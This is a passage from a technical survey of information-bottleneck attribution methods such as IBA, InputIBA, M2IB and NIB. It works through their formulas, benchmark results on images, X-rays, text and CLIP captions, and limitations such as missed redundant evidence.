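−ln(1 − λ) + [(1 − λ)² + λ²s²]/2 − ½.

With λ = 0.5 and s = 1, this is 0.693 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.44 nats, or 0.64 bits. Other values are below, in nats.

| Share kept, λ | Activation at its mean | One standard deviation away | Three standard deviations away |
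|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.055 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 1.44 |
| 0.9 | 1.81 | 2.21 | 5.45 |

An activation at its mean still incurs a penalty, because less noise gives later layers better evidence that its value is ordinary. For the same λ, unusual activations incur a larger penalty, so a bright patch partly reflects how unusual the activations are. The penalty grows without limit as λ approaches 1.

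The example also shows how much L_I overestimates the mutual information. If r is normally distributed and λ is always 0.5, L_I again averages 0.44 nats, but the true mutual information is ½ ln 2, or 0.35 nats. Duplicated channels widen the gap. Two identical channels with separate noise together carry 0.55 nats, but L_I is 0.89 nats because it treats them as independent.

### From the mask to a heat map

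The main version, the Per-Sample Bottleneck, fits a new mask to every image. It starts with λ at about 0.993 everywhere, so that the network behaves almost normally. It then takes ten optimisation steps, each averaging over ten copies of the image with different noise. The method also blurs the mask during optimisation, because layers that skip positions would otherwise leave a grid pattern on it.

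IBA then calculates how much information passes through each activation, adds up the 512 channels at each position and converts the sum to bits. It interpolates the 28 by 28 grid to the size of the image, usually 224 by 224, so each position covers 64 pixels. In a photograph of monkeys, Schulz and colleagues found up to 3 bits per pixel on the faces and almost none on the tree.

Their second version, the Readout Bottleneck, trains a small extra network on the whole training set to predict the mask. An image first passes through the classifier without noise while the small network collects activations from several depths. That network outputs a mask, and the image passes through the classifier again with the noise added. This version is faster for each new image, but Schulz and colleagues recommend the per-image version because it performed better.

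The choice of β matters a great deal. L_I is a sum over all k activations, so β is expressed as a multiple of 1/k. The results below are for ResNet-50, which classifies 76.0% of the test images correctly without a bottleneck.

| β | Average cost per activation, per-image mask | Accuracy, per-image mask | Accuracy, readout mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1/k | 0.525 | 96.3% | 75.6% |
| 1/k | 0.248 | 100% | 73.5% |
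| 10/k | 0.098 | 98.4% | 66.0% |
| 100/k | 0.019 | 42.7% | 30.2% |

When β is 1000/k or higher, the mask discards everything and the map is uniform. In *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) consider this dependence on β a serious weakness. They say the same of the random noise, which can lead the optimisation to different masks on different runs. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that the masks vary between runs but describe the variation as slight.

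The choice of layer matters too, because late layers have a coarse grid and the Gaussian approximation breaks down at early ones. Zhang and colleagues found that IBA also fails on recurrent networks. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) lists several later extensions of the method.

### Information about what?

The bits on an IBA map measure information about the activations R, not about the true label. L_I is an upper bound on how much of that information Z carries. ImageNet, the photograph collection in these experiments, has 1,000 classes, so a label has at most 10 bits of entropy. At β = 10/k, by contrast, an average of 0.098 nats per activation over 401,408 activations comes to about 57,000 bits per image. The label enters only through the cross-entropy, which makes the optimiser keep whatever this network needs to output class y.

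Zhang and colleagues offer a proof that, for a single image, minimising the cross-entropy also maximises the mutual information between Z and the label. They assume that all images in a small neighbourhood have the same label. Under that assumption, the label has no entropy within the neighbourhood, so its mutual information with Z is zero for every mask. A simpler reading is that the cross-entropy requires the chosen class to stay probable.

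The user chooses that class, and the choice affects what the map means. Schulz and colleagues used the correct class, so the optimiser could suppress activations that favour other classes, which explains how adding noise could raise accuracy from 76.0% to 98.4%. For a photograph that ResNet-50 originally misclassified, the map therefore shows evidence that could support the right answer, and doesn't explain the wrong one. Explaining the network's actual output requires setting y to that output. The readout network doesn't receive the correct class for a new image, and its masks never raised accuracy noticeably.

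IBA can also highlight a feature that is independent of the label. In the suppressor problem, the best model computes x₁ − 1.01·x₂, where x₂ is pure noise. If the bottleneck is placed directly on these two features, its treatment of x₂ depends on the input. At x₁ = −0.2 and x₂ = −1, the model's score is 0.81, which favours the class +1. Without x₂ the score would average −0.2 and favour the other class, so a mask that preserves the answer has to let some of x₂ through. At x₁ = 1.8 and x₂ = 0.8, x₂ counts against the class +1, so the mask can discard it. Evidence against the chosen class tends to disappear from the map in this way. The values that remain have no sign, because a divergence cannot be negative. Zhu and colleagues show an example in which a related bottleneck method, used to explain a dog prediction, also highlights a cat's face.

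### The original experiments

Schulz and colleagues compared IBA with ten other methods on ResNet-50 and on VGG-16, an older convolutional network with 16 weight layers. One test used 11,849 ImageNet photographs in which a human-drawn box around the object covers less than a third of the image. For a box of n pixels, they measured the share of the n highest-scored pixels that lay inside it. The per-image version with β = 10/k scored 0.620 on ResNet-50 and 0.593 on VGG-16. The best competing scores were 0.468 and 0.441, and random maps scored 0.167.

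This is a large lead, but the score measures how well a map finds the object. If a network recognised locomotives by their tracks, a perfectly accurate map would highlight the tracks and score badly.

Another test, on the full validation set, replaced square tiles of each image with a constant colour, once from the highest-scored tile to the lowest and once in reverse. The test score is the area between the two curves of class probability, so a map does well if replacing its highest-scored tiles quickly destroys the prediction and replacing its lowest-scored tiles has little effect. The best competing method was GuidedGrad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with a modified gradient.

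| | ResNet-50, 8×8 tiles | ResNet-50, 14×14 tiles | VGG-16, 8×8 tiles | VGG-16, 14×14 tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBA, per image, β = 10/k | 0.572 | 0.571 | 0.582 | 0.585 |
| IBA, readout, β = 10/k | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.490 | 0.536 |
| GuidedGrad-CAM | 0.565 | 0.577 | 0.555 | 0.576 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | 0.541 | 0.510 | 0.517 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.401 | 0.424 | 0.420 | 0.453 |

IBA's margins over GuidedGrad-CAM are small, and the comparison favours IBA because Schulz and colleagues tuned its settings on this measure but ran the other methods with the settings their inventors suggested. This objection applies less to the box test.

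They also masked random sets of pixels in 1,000 images and correlated the total score of the masked pixels with the drop in the class score. With 8 by 8 tiles, IBA had the highest correlation on both networks once the masks covered more than 2% of the image, though correlations for most methods were around 0.3 or lower.

### What a score of zero guarantees

In their abstract, Schulz and colleagues claim to guarantee that regions scored close to zero "are not necessary for the network's decision". Part of this is certain. An activation scores zero only if λ = 0, which means the later layers received only noise in its place. If the network still gives the chosen class a high probability, it can reach that answer without those activations. This conclusion applies to all the zero-scored positions in one map together, because the mask replaced them all at once.

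However, this depends on the network still predicting the correct class under the mask. At β = 1000/k, every position scores about zero, but the probability of the correct class is also zero, so the map doesn't show which regions are informative. Even at 100/k, the network misclassifies more than half the images. An IBA map should therefore include the class probability that the network gives under the mask.

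A value "close to zero" also guarantees much less than zero would, and the method's formula for λ never gives exactly zero. Suppose all 512 channels at one position have λ = 0.1 and lie one standard deviation from their means. Together they contribute 7.9 nats, or 11 bits, to L_I, which is only 0.18 bits per pixel when spread over 64 pixels. The position would look almost empty on a colour scale that runs to 3 bits, yet 11 bits would be enough to specify one of 1,000 classes. L_I is an upper bound, so the true amount may be far smaller, but the bound doesn't rule out 11 bits.

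The guarantee also does not transfer exactly to pixels, because an activation in a hidden layer depends on a patch of the image wider than the 8 by 8 square that the heat map assigns to it. Pixels under a dark position can therefore still influence the answer through neighbouring bright positions.

The most important limit concerns redundant evidence. Schulz and colleagues note that information from a zero-scored area "might still be used when no noise is added", and that their method may discard some of the evidence when a photograph contains several objects of the same class. If either of two monkeys is enough for the answer "monkey", a map that highlights only the left one correctly implies that the right one is unnecessary, even though the right one may be just as informative. Another run might highlight only the right one, but it would be a mistake to combine the two maps and conclude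 that the network needs neither monkey.

The information penalty L_I itself favors dropping duplicates in IBA. For two identical activations one standard deviation from their mean, passing only one at λ = 0.5 gives later layers the same signal-to-noise ratio as passing both at λ = 0.41 and pooling them. The true information is 0.35 nats either way, but L_I is 0.44 nats for the single activation and 0.58 for the pair.

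Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Do Explanations Explain?* on a network trained on ImageNet. They started from images of random noise and optimised two patches in each so that either patch alone gave the same output as both. Across these images, the correlation between IBA's scores for the two patches was −0.22, so when one patch scored higher, the other tended to score lower. The correlation was +0.24 for Grad-CAM and −0.68 for a method that explicitly searches for the smallest sufficient region, so IBA favours one patch much less strictly than that method does.

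The same team tested whether a bright region is necessarily relevant. In 1,000 noise images, they placed one patch that raised the output for a class and another designed to have no effect on it. IBA's score for the useless patch, relative to the total, was 0.21, compared with 0.14 for Grad-CAM and 0.53 for Integrated Gradients. When an image contained only one patch and they asked about a class it didn't affect, IBA still tended somewhat to highlight the patch. These images are very unlike photographs, so the rates may not carry over, but the results show that the guarantee for dark regions doesn't extend to bright ones.

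### Searching for all the informative regions

A doctor reading a chest X-ray usually wants to find every sign of disease. Khakzar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining COVID-19 and Thoracic Pathology Model Predictions by Identifying Informative Input Features*, therefore turned the task around. IBA keeps as little as possible while preserving the answer, and their Inverse IBA deletes as little as possible while destroying it. It swaps the signal and the noise in the prediction term,

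Z_inv = λε + (1 − λ)R,

and minimises β·L_I − L_CE(Z_inv). A high λ now marks an activation whose replacement by noise hurts the prediction, and the information cost keeps λ low elsewhere. With two redundant regions, deleting one changes nothing, so Inverse IBA has to mark both.

They claim that this finds every predictive feature, but that is too strong. If the network needs two regions together, deleting either one already destroys the answer, and the cost discourages marking the second. In the ideal case, the two methods have opposite blind spots:

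| | Either region is enough | Both regions are needed |
|---|---|---|
| IBA marks | one | both |
| Inverse IBA marks | both | one |

Running both methods would help to tell these cases apart.

The researchers applied Inverse IBA to DenseNet-121 networks trained on two sets of chest X-rays. In one set, BrixIA, each of six lung regions has a severity grade from 0 to 3. For one patient, IBA highlighted two grade-3 regions, which were enough for the network to detect that grade. Inverse IBA highlighted all the grade-3 regions, but also one grade-1 region. Deleting the regions Inverse IBA found changed the network's output more than deleting an equal area chosen by IBA.

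Inverse IBA matched human annotations better than IBA on one dataset but worse on the other. The score is the area shared by the map and the annotated region, divided by the total area they cover together, so 1 is a perfect match. On BrixIA, Inverse IBA scored higher for all three severity detectors, for example 0.245 against 0.130 for grade 2. On NIH ChestX-ray8, it scored 0.088 against IBA's 0.114. Keeping only the areas where IBA maps from three different layers agreed raised the score to 0.189, which is still low.

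They also trained two classifiers on the NIH images, one with extra weight on the rarer positive cases. Their areas under the ROC curve (a standard measure of accuracy) were almost equal, at 0.790 and 0.788. But the overlap between their Inverse IBA maps and the annotated disease was 0.024 for the ordinary classifier and 0.065 for the weighted one. The X-rays and diagnoses were the same for both, so the difference between the maps came only from the networks.

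Another adaptation handles networks that output a number. The team trained one to predict only the total severity of a BrixIA image, from 0 to 18. The correlation between its map and the severity of the individual regions was 0.44 or 0.48, depending on the version of the objective, and almost 0 for random maps. Training on totals alone had apparently taught the network something about where the disease was.

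### Diagnosis and severity from CT scans

*Information Bottleneck Attribution for Visual Explanations of Diagnosis and Prognosis* (Demir, Irmakci and colleagues, 2021) used the original IBA to find Covid-19 lesions in CT scans without training on outlined lesions. The dataset had 1,110 scans from Moscow hospitals, 254 of them healthy. The researchers trained a network to separate healthy from unhealthy scans, applied IBA and Grad-CAM to it, and asked four physicians to compare the maps for 30 scans. The physicians preferred IBA in most cases and rated its localisation satisfactory in most. In the examples, Grad-CAM's maps often spread well beyond the lesions.

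The ratings show that the bright regions matched what physicians recognise as disease. This is useful for locating lesions but is weak evidence about how the network classifies scans. The network also classified only 73.9% of the test cases correctly, while calling every scan unhealthy would have been right about 77% of the time.

Demir and colleagues also hoped to estimate severity from the maps, but searching for a sufficient set makes this harder. They report that IBA tends to underestimate the diseased area, and they attribute this to its minimising information. The dataset's severity grades are based on the share of the lung affected, with moderate disease starting at 25% and severe disease at 50%. A map that omits lesions the classifier doesn't need could therefore put a patient in too mild a grade.

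## How can predictive information be located on the input itself?

IBA measures information in a hidden layer, so it scores activations, and those scores must be interpolated to the pixels. This is a problem for a doctor who needs the outline of a lesion. It is worse for text, where a hidden activation may not correspond to any particular word. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues proposed InputIBA, which places the bottleneck on the input and uses a deep layer only as a guide.

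### Why IBA does not work directly on pixels

Running IBA at an earlier layer gives a finer grid, but the map can fail to isolate the object. Zhang and colleagues tried this with VGG-16 on a photograph of a broom. At conv4_1, the eighth of the network's 13 convolutional layers, the map covered a trashcan and outer areas of the image as well as the broom. At conv1_1, the first layer, the scores spread almost evenly over the image and the broom nearly vanished.

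The deep map is blurry because conv4_1 has only 28 by 28 positions, like the ResNet-50 layer that Schulz and colleagues used. The *InputIBA* project page attributes the scores on the trashcan to IBA's averaging over channels.

The broom vanishes at the early layer because of the information penalty. Zhang and colleagues consider IBA's reference distribution of independent normal values reasonable for deep layers. Near the input, however, it overestimates the information, partly because neighbouring pixels are often near-copies. Suppose nine pixels are exact copies of one normally distributed value and the mask keeps half of each (λ = 0.5). The patch then carries ½ ln 10 = 1.15 nats, because all nine noisy copies reflect the same value. IBA's penalty averages 0.44 nats per pixel, or 3.99 in total. This is about three and a half times too high, so the optimiser adds noise to more of the image,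 including parts the network needs.

### The three stages of InputIBA

InputIBA first applies ordinary IBA at a deep layer (conv4_1 in the VGG-16 experiments). This gives a mask λ* and a noisy version of the layer's activations, Z* = λ*R + (1 − λ*)ε.

The method then searches for a mask on the pixels that has the same effect. Let f be the part of the network between the image and conv4_1. InputIBA mixes the image x with noise,

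Z_G = λ_G·x + (1 − λ_G)·ε_G,

and adjusts the mask λ_G, along with the mean and spread of the noise, until f(Z_G) has nearly the same distribution as Z*. It does this by adversarial training. A separate network, called the discriminator, learns to tell the activations of masked images from 200 samples of Z*, while the mask changes to make them harder to tell apart. The training minimises the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. The resulting λ_G lets through the pixels that give rise to the deep activations IBA kept.

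The match can only be approximate because Z* has independent noise on every activation, whereas noise on one pixel spreads through the layers and disturbs many activations together. Several different pixel masks may also match Z* about equally well.

In the last stage, InputIBA optimises another pixel mask, Λ, over 60 steps. It again minimises the cross-entropy plus β times an information penalty. The mask λ_G enters the penalty as a prior expectation about which pixels should pass. The final map is the optimised mask Λ*, which shows the share of each pixel that the method keeps, so its values are not in bits as IBA's are.

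### How the prior changes the cost of a pixel

The penalty is the divergence between the distribution of what passes through the bottleneck for this image and a reference distribution. For each pixel, the bottleneck passes a mixture of the original value and noise, with mean Λx + (1 − Λ)μ and standard deviation (1 − Λ)σ, where μ and σ are the pixel's usual mean and standard deviation. IBA's reference would have mean μ and standard deviation σ. InputIBA builds its reference from the already masked image Z_G, so its mean is λ_GΛx + (1 − λ_GΛ)μ and its standard deviation is (1 − λ_GΛ)σ.

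Inserting these values into the standard formula for the divergence of two normal distributions gives Proposition 3 of Zhang and colleagues. With s = (x − μ)/σ, the cost of one pixel is

ln[(1 − λ_GΛ)/(1 − Λ)] + [(1 − Λ)² + Λ²(1 − λ_G)²s²] / [2(1 − λ_GΛ)²] − ½.

The table gives some values in nats.

| Prior mask λ_G | Λ = 0.5, s = 1 | Λ = 0.5, s = 3 | Λ = 0.9, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 1.44 | 2.21 |
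| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 1.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.013 | 0.046 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At λ_G = 0, the formula reduces to IBA's. At λ_G = 0.9, it assigns about 35 times less information to keeping half of a pixel that is one standard deviation from its mean, because the reference already contains most of that pixel. At λ_G = 1, it assigns the pixel zero information.

The prior therefore lowers the penalty for passing pixels that the deep layer favours. Other pixels incur the full penalty or close to it, but they can still pass if the network's answer depends on them. This helps with the vanishing broom, but the final map also tends to reproduce IBA's selection. If IBA keeps only one of two monkeys because either is enough for the answer, the other monkey's pixels will tend to have a low λ_G and a high penalty.

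### Assumptions behind the formula

The reference distribution in Proposition 3 holds only if both mixing steps use the same random noise. Substituting Z_G into ΛZ_G + (1 − Λ)ε leaves two noise terms, Λ(1 − λ_G)ε_G and (1 − Λ)ε. If ε_G and ε are the same draw, their coefficients add up to 1 − λ_GΛ, which matches the formula. If they are independent draws with the same spread, their variances add. At Λ = 0.5 and λ_G = 0, the reference variance is then 0.5σ², half the stated value. Zhang and colleagues give ε_G its own learned mean and standard deviation, so strictly it can't be the same draw as ε.

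The mistake has a limited effect on the prior. If the draws were independent, the penalty at Λ = 0.5 and s = 1 would be 0.35 nats for λ_G = 0 and 0.005 nats for λ_G = 0.9, so the discount would be even larger.

InputIBA also treats pixels as independent, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that dropping this assumption would give a better approximation. *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (2020), which applied IBA to language models, defends the same assumption because it can only overestimate the mutual information. This is true for IBA, whose reference distribution is the same for every image, but InputIBA's reference depends on the image through x and λ_G, so its estimate can fall well below the true mutual information. For a normally distributed pixel and Λ = 0.5, the mutual information between the pixel and its noisy version is 0.35 nats whatever the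 prior, but at λ_G = 0.9 InputIBA's formula gives an average of 0.013 nats.

Zhang and colleagues restrict their explanations to a small neighbourhood around one image, where pixel values barely vary and there is little information to measure. A small value is therefore less surprising. The penalty is better understood as a term that guides the search, since it can't be read as information measured over a whole dataset. Evidence for the map has to come from experiments.

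### Results on photographs and film reviews

Zhang and colleagues tested InputIBA on ImageNet photographs with VGG-16. They compared it with IBA and five other methods, including DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values in deep networks; Guided Backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative signals in the backward pass; and extremal perturbations, which searches for a smooth mask of fixed area that preserves the prediction. The first two columns below show insertion and deletion scores for 2,000 images. The last shows a measure of overlap with a human-drawn box around the object for 1,000 images.

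| | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Overlap with box |
|---|---|---|---|
| InputIBA | 0.710 | 0.045 | 0.476 |
| IBA | 0.713 | 0.090 | 0.356 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.703 | 0.133 | 0.283 |
| Extremal perturbations | 0.676 | 0.135 | 0.421 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.529 | 0.132 | 0.421 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.430 | 0.196 | 0.183 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.358 | 0.210 | 0.155 |

The paper describes InputIBA as the best method on this test, but IBA is slightly ahead on insertion, by less than the standard error. InputIBA's clear gain is on deletion, where its score is half of IBA's. The deletion test paints pixels black, ten at a time, so a fine-grained map scatters black specks over the image, and the specks themselves may confuse the network. They can't fully explain the gain, though, because Integrated Gradients also gives fine-grained maps and has the worst deletion score.

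Zhang and colleagues tested InputIBA with Sensitivity-N, the correlation test with randomly masked pixels that Schulz and colleagues used. InputIBA did best of all the methods once the masked sets contained more than about 100 pixels. It also passed the randomisation test on 1,000 images. As the network's weights were replaced with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, the new maps' similarity to the originals quickly fell towards zero.

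The remove-and-retrain test (ROAR) was less favourable to InputIBA. It requires training a new network for each method and each share of removed pixels, so Zhang and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs. Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations did slightly better than IBA and InputIBA. Zhang and colleagues suspected that smooth maps have an advantage, and the difference disappeared when they blurred the InputIBA maps. This supports their suspicion, but it also means ROAR gave no evidence for the fine detail that InputIBA was designed to provide. With Integrated Gradients, DeepSHAP and Guided Backpropagation, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels were removed.

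The text experiment used a four-layer LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one word at a time, trained to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. In the published example, IBA gave high scores to every word, while InputIBA gave high scores to a smaller set of relevant words. IBA scores the network's hidden states, and the hidden state at one word also contains information from earlier words, so its score doesn't measure the importance of that word alone. On Sensitivity-N, InputIBA had the highest correlation as long as the test removed less than half of the words, and LIME also did well. Integrated Gradients did much better on reviews than on photographs, so the ranking of methods in the table may not carry over to other kinds of data.

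InputIBA is slow. It took 24 seconds to produce one map for VGG-16 on a high-end graphics card, which mainly matters to anyone who wants maps for a whole dataset. The method is also complex, which Zhang and colleagues list as a limitation.

*Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) applies the same general idea to time series, such as heart recordings. It looks for a part X′ of the series X that minimises I(X;X′) − α·I(X′;Y), where Y is the label. It then looks for counterfactuals, which are changes that would alter the prediction, only within X′. This could fail when the evidence is redundant. If either of two abnormal heartbeats is enough for a diagnosis, the smallest X′ contains only one of them, and correcting that one does not change the diagnosis.

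### Overlap with the object is not evidence of information

InputIBA also clearly outperforms IBA on overlap with the object's bounding box. The measure, called the effective heat ratio, keeps the pixels above a threshold and divides the total score inside the box by the number of pixels kept. It repeats this across many thresholds and takes the area under the resulting curve.

Zhang and colleagues introduced the newer measure because the one that Schulz and colleagues used for IBA depends only on the ranking of pixels. Suppose a box covers a quarter of the image. A map with scores of 1 inside the box and 0.25 outside is perfect on the older measure but not on the newer one, and the same is true of a map with 0.25 inside and 0 outside. The penalty for the second map is odd, because multiplying all its scores by four would make it perfect without changing the ranking of pixels.

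The more serious problem, which affects every measure of this kind, is that the information a network uses may lie outside the object's box, as with the locomotive recognised by its tracks. *CIGMA*, a framework for explaining the internal computation of vision transformers, starts from the observation that these networks often rely on correlations with the background. The trashcan in the broom photograph, which Zhang and colleagues call irrelevant, may be an example. Brooms and trashcans often occur together, so the trashcan may well be informative about the label, and the network may use it. The photograph alone can't show whether it does, but covering the trashcan and checking the probability of "broom" would be a start.

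A map can also cover the object without showing what the network uses, since some parts of an object may not affect the prediction. In the table above, Guided Backpropagation has a better overlap score than IBA, but it did badly on ROAR. Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that it largely reconstructs the image and that its maps hardly change when the network's weights are randomized.

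Murphy and Shrestha found a similar conflict on ResNet-50 when they tested Reveal-IG. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, placed 57% of its positive scores inside the object's outline, against 52% for Integrated Gradients. But when they ranked pixels by those same scores for insertion and deletion, SmoothGrad scored 0.020 and Integrated Gradients 0.076, so SmoothGrad was worse at identifying the pixels that raised the network's output.

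Wang, Rudner and Wilson (2023) point out in *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* that a low overlap score is also hard to interpret, because the map may be inaccurate or the model may rely on the wrong region.

### Bottlenecks in transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and represents each as a list of numbers called a token. Language transformers do the same with words or pieces of words. In both, the layers repeatedly use attention, which lets every token take in information from the others. *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* adds noise to the tokens of a language model and sums the information over each token's numbers, which gives a score per token without interpolation. But attention has already mixed the tokens before they reach a deep layer, so a token's score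 there may partly reflect other tokens.

The choice of layer also changes the map. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers*, applied IBA to different layers of the same network. In one photograph, an early layer highlighted a barrel, while two later layers highlighted the tops and the bottoms of some wheels. Maps differed more when the layers were further apart. The layer with the best insertion and deletion scores varied from image to image.

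Averaging the maps from several layers improved the scores, but only for images that the network classified with high confidence. Hong and colleagues therefore proposed a comprehensive bottleneck, CoIBA, which inserts noise at many layers in one pass and uses the same mask throughout:

Z_l = λR′_l + (1 − λ)ε_l.

R′_l is what layer l computes from the noisy output of the layer before it. The mask λ has one value per patch, which applies to every layer and to every number in the patch's token. The method maximises the information that the last bottleneck carries about the class, minus the weighted average of the information passing through each bottleneck. Hong and colleagues report that its maps are more faithful than those of earlier methods.

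Sharing the mask makes removal more thorough. If IBA replaces a patch with noise at one layer, attention can write information from other patches into the same position at the next layer. CoIBA replaces that position at every targeted layer, so if λ = 0 and the prediction stays the same, it doesn't depend on that position in any of those layers. Partial masking also has a stronger effect than in IBA. If we ignore what the layers add, a signal that passes through eight bottlenecks at λ = 0.9 shrinks to 0.9⁸, or 43%, of its original size.

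As with IBA, the guarantee does not extend to the pixels. The supplement to *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers* gives layer 4 as the starting point for base-size models and layer 8 for large ones. In earlier layers, attention can move information out of a patch that later appears dark and into one that appears bright.

*From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) limits the flow of information between patches while a vision transformer is being trained, by placing bottlenecks on what attention adds to each token. The resulting explanation applies only to a network trained with these bottlenecks, not to one already trained without them.

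### What makes an image match a caption?

Some models, such as CLIP, have no labels to explain. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which each produce a vector called an embedding. It was trained on 400 million image-text pairs so that the embeddings of an image and its caption point in similar directions. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, measures how well an image and a text match.

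Wang and colleagues adapted IBA to such models by using the caption in place of the label. Their method, multi-modal information bottleneck attribution (M2IB), puts a bottleneck Z inside the image encoder and maximises

I(Z; E_text) − β·I(Z; X_image),

where E_text is the embedding of the caption. A second bottleneck in the text encoder does the same for the words, with the image's embedding as the target. The first term is intractable, so Wang and colleagues replace it with the log-probability of the caption's embedding under a normal distribution centred on the embedding that the masked image produces. Up to a constant, this is minus half the squared distance between the two vectors. For vectors of length 1, half the squared distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity. M2IB therefore searches for the noisiest image representation that still matches the caption, and the information it seeks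 is about the caption as CLIP encodes it.

Wang and colleagues used a version of CLIP that divides a 224-pixel image into patches of 32 by 32 pixels, so the map starts from a 7 by 7 grid. This is much coarser than the 28 by 28 grid that InputIBA was meant to improve on.

Wang and colleagues compared M2IB with five other methods on captioned web images and on chest X-rays with short medical descriptions. One measure was the share of image-text pairs whose similarity rises when only the highlighted part remains. For web images, this share was 41.6% with M2IB and 37.4% with the next best method, and for X-rays it was 45.9% and 35.1%. The results for text were mixed. On the medical descriptions, RISE, which tries many random masks, scored 57.2% and M2IB 35.5%. Wang and colleagues explain that a short text has few possible masks, so trying many of them works well. RISE was slower, however, taking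 7.8 seconds per pair compared with 1.2 for M2IB.

The X-ray results also show that methods can score almost the same on overlap with a box but differ widely on another test. M2IB's overlap with the annotated regions was 22.6%, and two other methods reached 21.6% or slightly more. But in a variant of ROAR, where a higher score means that removing the highlighted pixels did more damage, M2IB scored 38.7 and those two methods scored about 25.

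M2IB's maps changed when Wang and colleagues randomised the model's weights, but they also depended heavily on the layer, the amount of noise and β. In some photographs the map covered only a fraction of a bridge or the sea. Wang and colleagues think the model probably relies on a few patterns. The bottleneck could also be dropping redundant evidence, which would produce the same map even if the model used the whole bridge.

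### Removing the noise

Zhu and colleagues wanted to avoid the random noise and the choice of β. Their narrowing information bottleneck (NIB) multiplies all the activations z at one layer by a single number λ and lets the noise shrink to zero. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the similarity S between image and caption changes, and NIB divides this change among the positions. The score of position i, summed over its channels c, is

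A_i = Σ_c z_ic · ∫₀¹ ∂S(λz)/∂(λz_ic) dλ.

This is Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros, applied to a hidden layer. The scores add up to the total change in similarity and, unlike those of IBA and M2IB, can be negative. They measure shares of this change rather than information. Removing the noise also removes the bottleneck in the information-theoretic sense. Multiplying the activations by 0.01 loses no information, because dividing by 0.01 recovers them exactly, so the mutual information stays the same until λ reaches zero.

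Zhu and colleagues report that NIB beats earlier methods across all their datasets, but their results include exceptions. On ImageNet pictures, for example, RISE raised the similarity for 54% of pairs and NIB for 53.1%. NIB's largest gains were on text. On web captions, keeping only the highlighted words lowered the similarity score by an average of 0.27 with NIB and 1.71 with M2IB; a smaller drop is better.

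The size of this gain is open to doubt. Wang and colleagues had measured 1.06 for M2IB on text from the same collection. NIB's drop also worsened as Zhu and colleagues computed the integral with more steps, from 0.21 with five steps to 0.27 with ten and 0.47 with twenty. A method whose scores are defined by an integral should improve, or at least stabilize, as the calculation becomes more exact. Removing β also did not eliminate the need for tuning, since moving from layer 9 to layer 3 on ImageNet cut the share of texts with increased similarity from 56.1% to 31.9%.

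### Captions that do not fit

Using a bottleneck to preserve a match assumes that there is one. If someone pairs a photograph of a beach with the caption "a red bus", M2IB still searches for the part of the photograph that best fits the caption and may highlight something. Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026), in *TIB*, call such highlights "forced explanations". Mismatched pairs are common in practice. Huang and colleagues cite a study of a large video collection in which more than half of the clips did not fit their captions.

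The tempered information bottleneck adds a small network that predicts a variance σ² for each pair. A high variance means the pair looks unreliable. The method divides the matching term by σ², so such a pair has less influence on the mask. A further term stops the variance from growing without limit. The variance also sets the amount of noise in the bottleneck.

To check that a high variance doesn't just mean a difficult caption, Huang and colleagues had a language model rewrite captions in vaguer words that still fitted the picture. "A busy bus station" became a description of a transit hub full of travellers. With more optimisation steps, the variance fell substantially for these pairs but stayed high for captions with deliberate errors.

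On photographs with outlined objects, the overlap between map and object was 16.3% for correct captions, compared with 14.2% for M2IB and 12.0% for NIB. For deliberately wrong captions, it was 11.8%, compared with 8.7% and 7.1%. Huang and colleagues count the higher overlap as a success in both cases. This is questionable for wrong captions, because a method that avoids forced explanations should highlight less of the object when the caption doesn't describe it.

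On web captions, the tempered bottleneck raised the similarity for more pairs than the other methods did, but M2IB had the smallest drop for text at 0.90, followed by the tempered bottleneck at 1.10 and NIB at 1.13. Zhu and colleagues had found the opposite order for M2IB and NIB on the same measure.

The predicted variance may be more useful as a warning than as a correction to the map. When Huang and colleagues left out the 20% of pairs with the highest variance, average scores improved for all four methods they compared, including Grad-CAM, which does not use the variance.

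## Can a network learn to pick the informative features without giving the answer away?

IBA and InputIBA search for a new mask for every input, which can be slow. Other methods train a network, called the selector, on a whole dataset so that it can output a mask in a single pass. A second network, the predictor, must produce the answer from only the features that the selector kept. If the predictor does well, those features appear to contain the predictive information. However, the predictor's input also reveals which features the selector kept, and that choice alone may give away the answer.

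### Training a selector and a predictor together

*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) proposed a method of this kind called L2X. The user provides a trained model and a number k, and L2X looks for the selector that maximises the mutual information I(X_S;Y), where S is the set of k features chosen for each input and Y is the model's output, not the true label.

This mutual information depends on P(Y|x_S), the probability of each output given the selected features, which is unknown. L2X trains the predictor Q to estimate it. A wrong forecast always has a higher expected log loss than the right one, so

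I(X_S;Y) ≥ H(Y) + E[log Q(Y|x_S)].

Training adjusts both networks to raise the right-hand side. A better predictor brings the bound closer to the true value, and a better selector raises that value. L2X sets the removed features to zero, so one predictor can handle every possible set of selected features.

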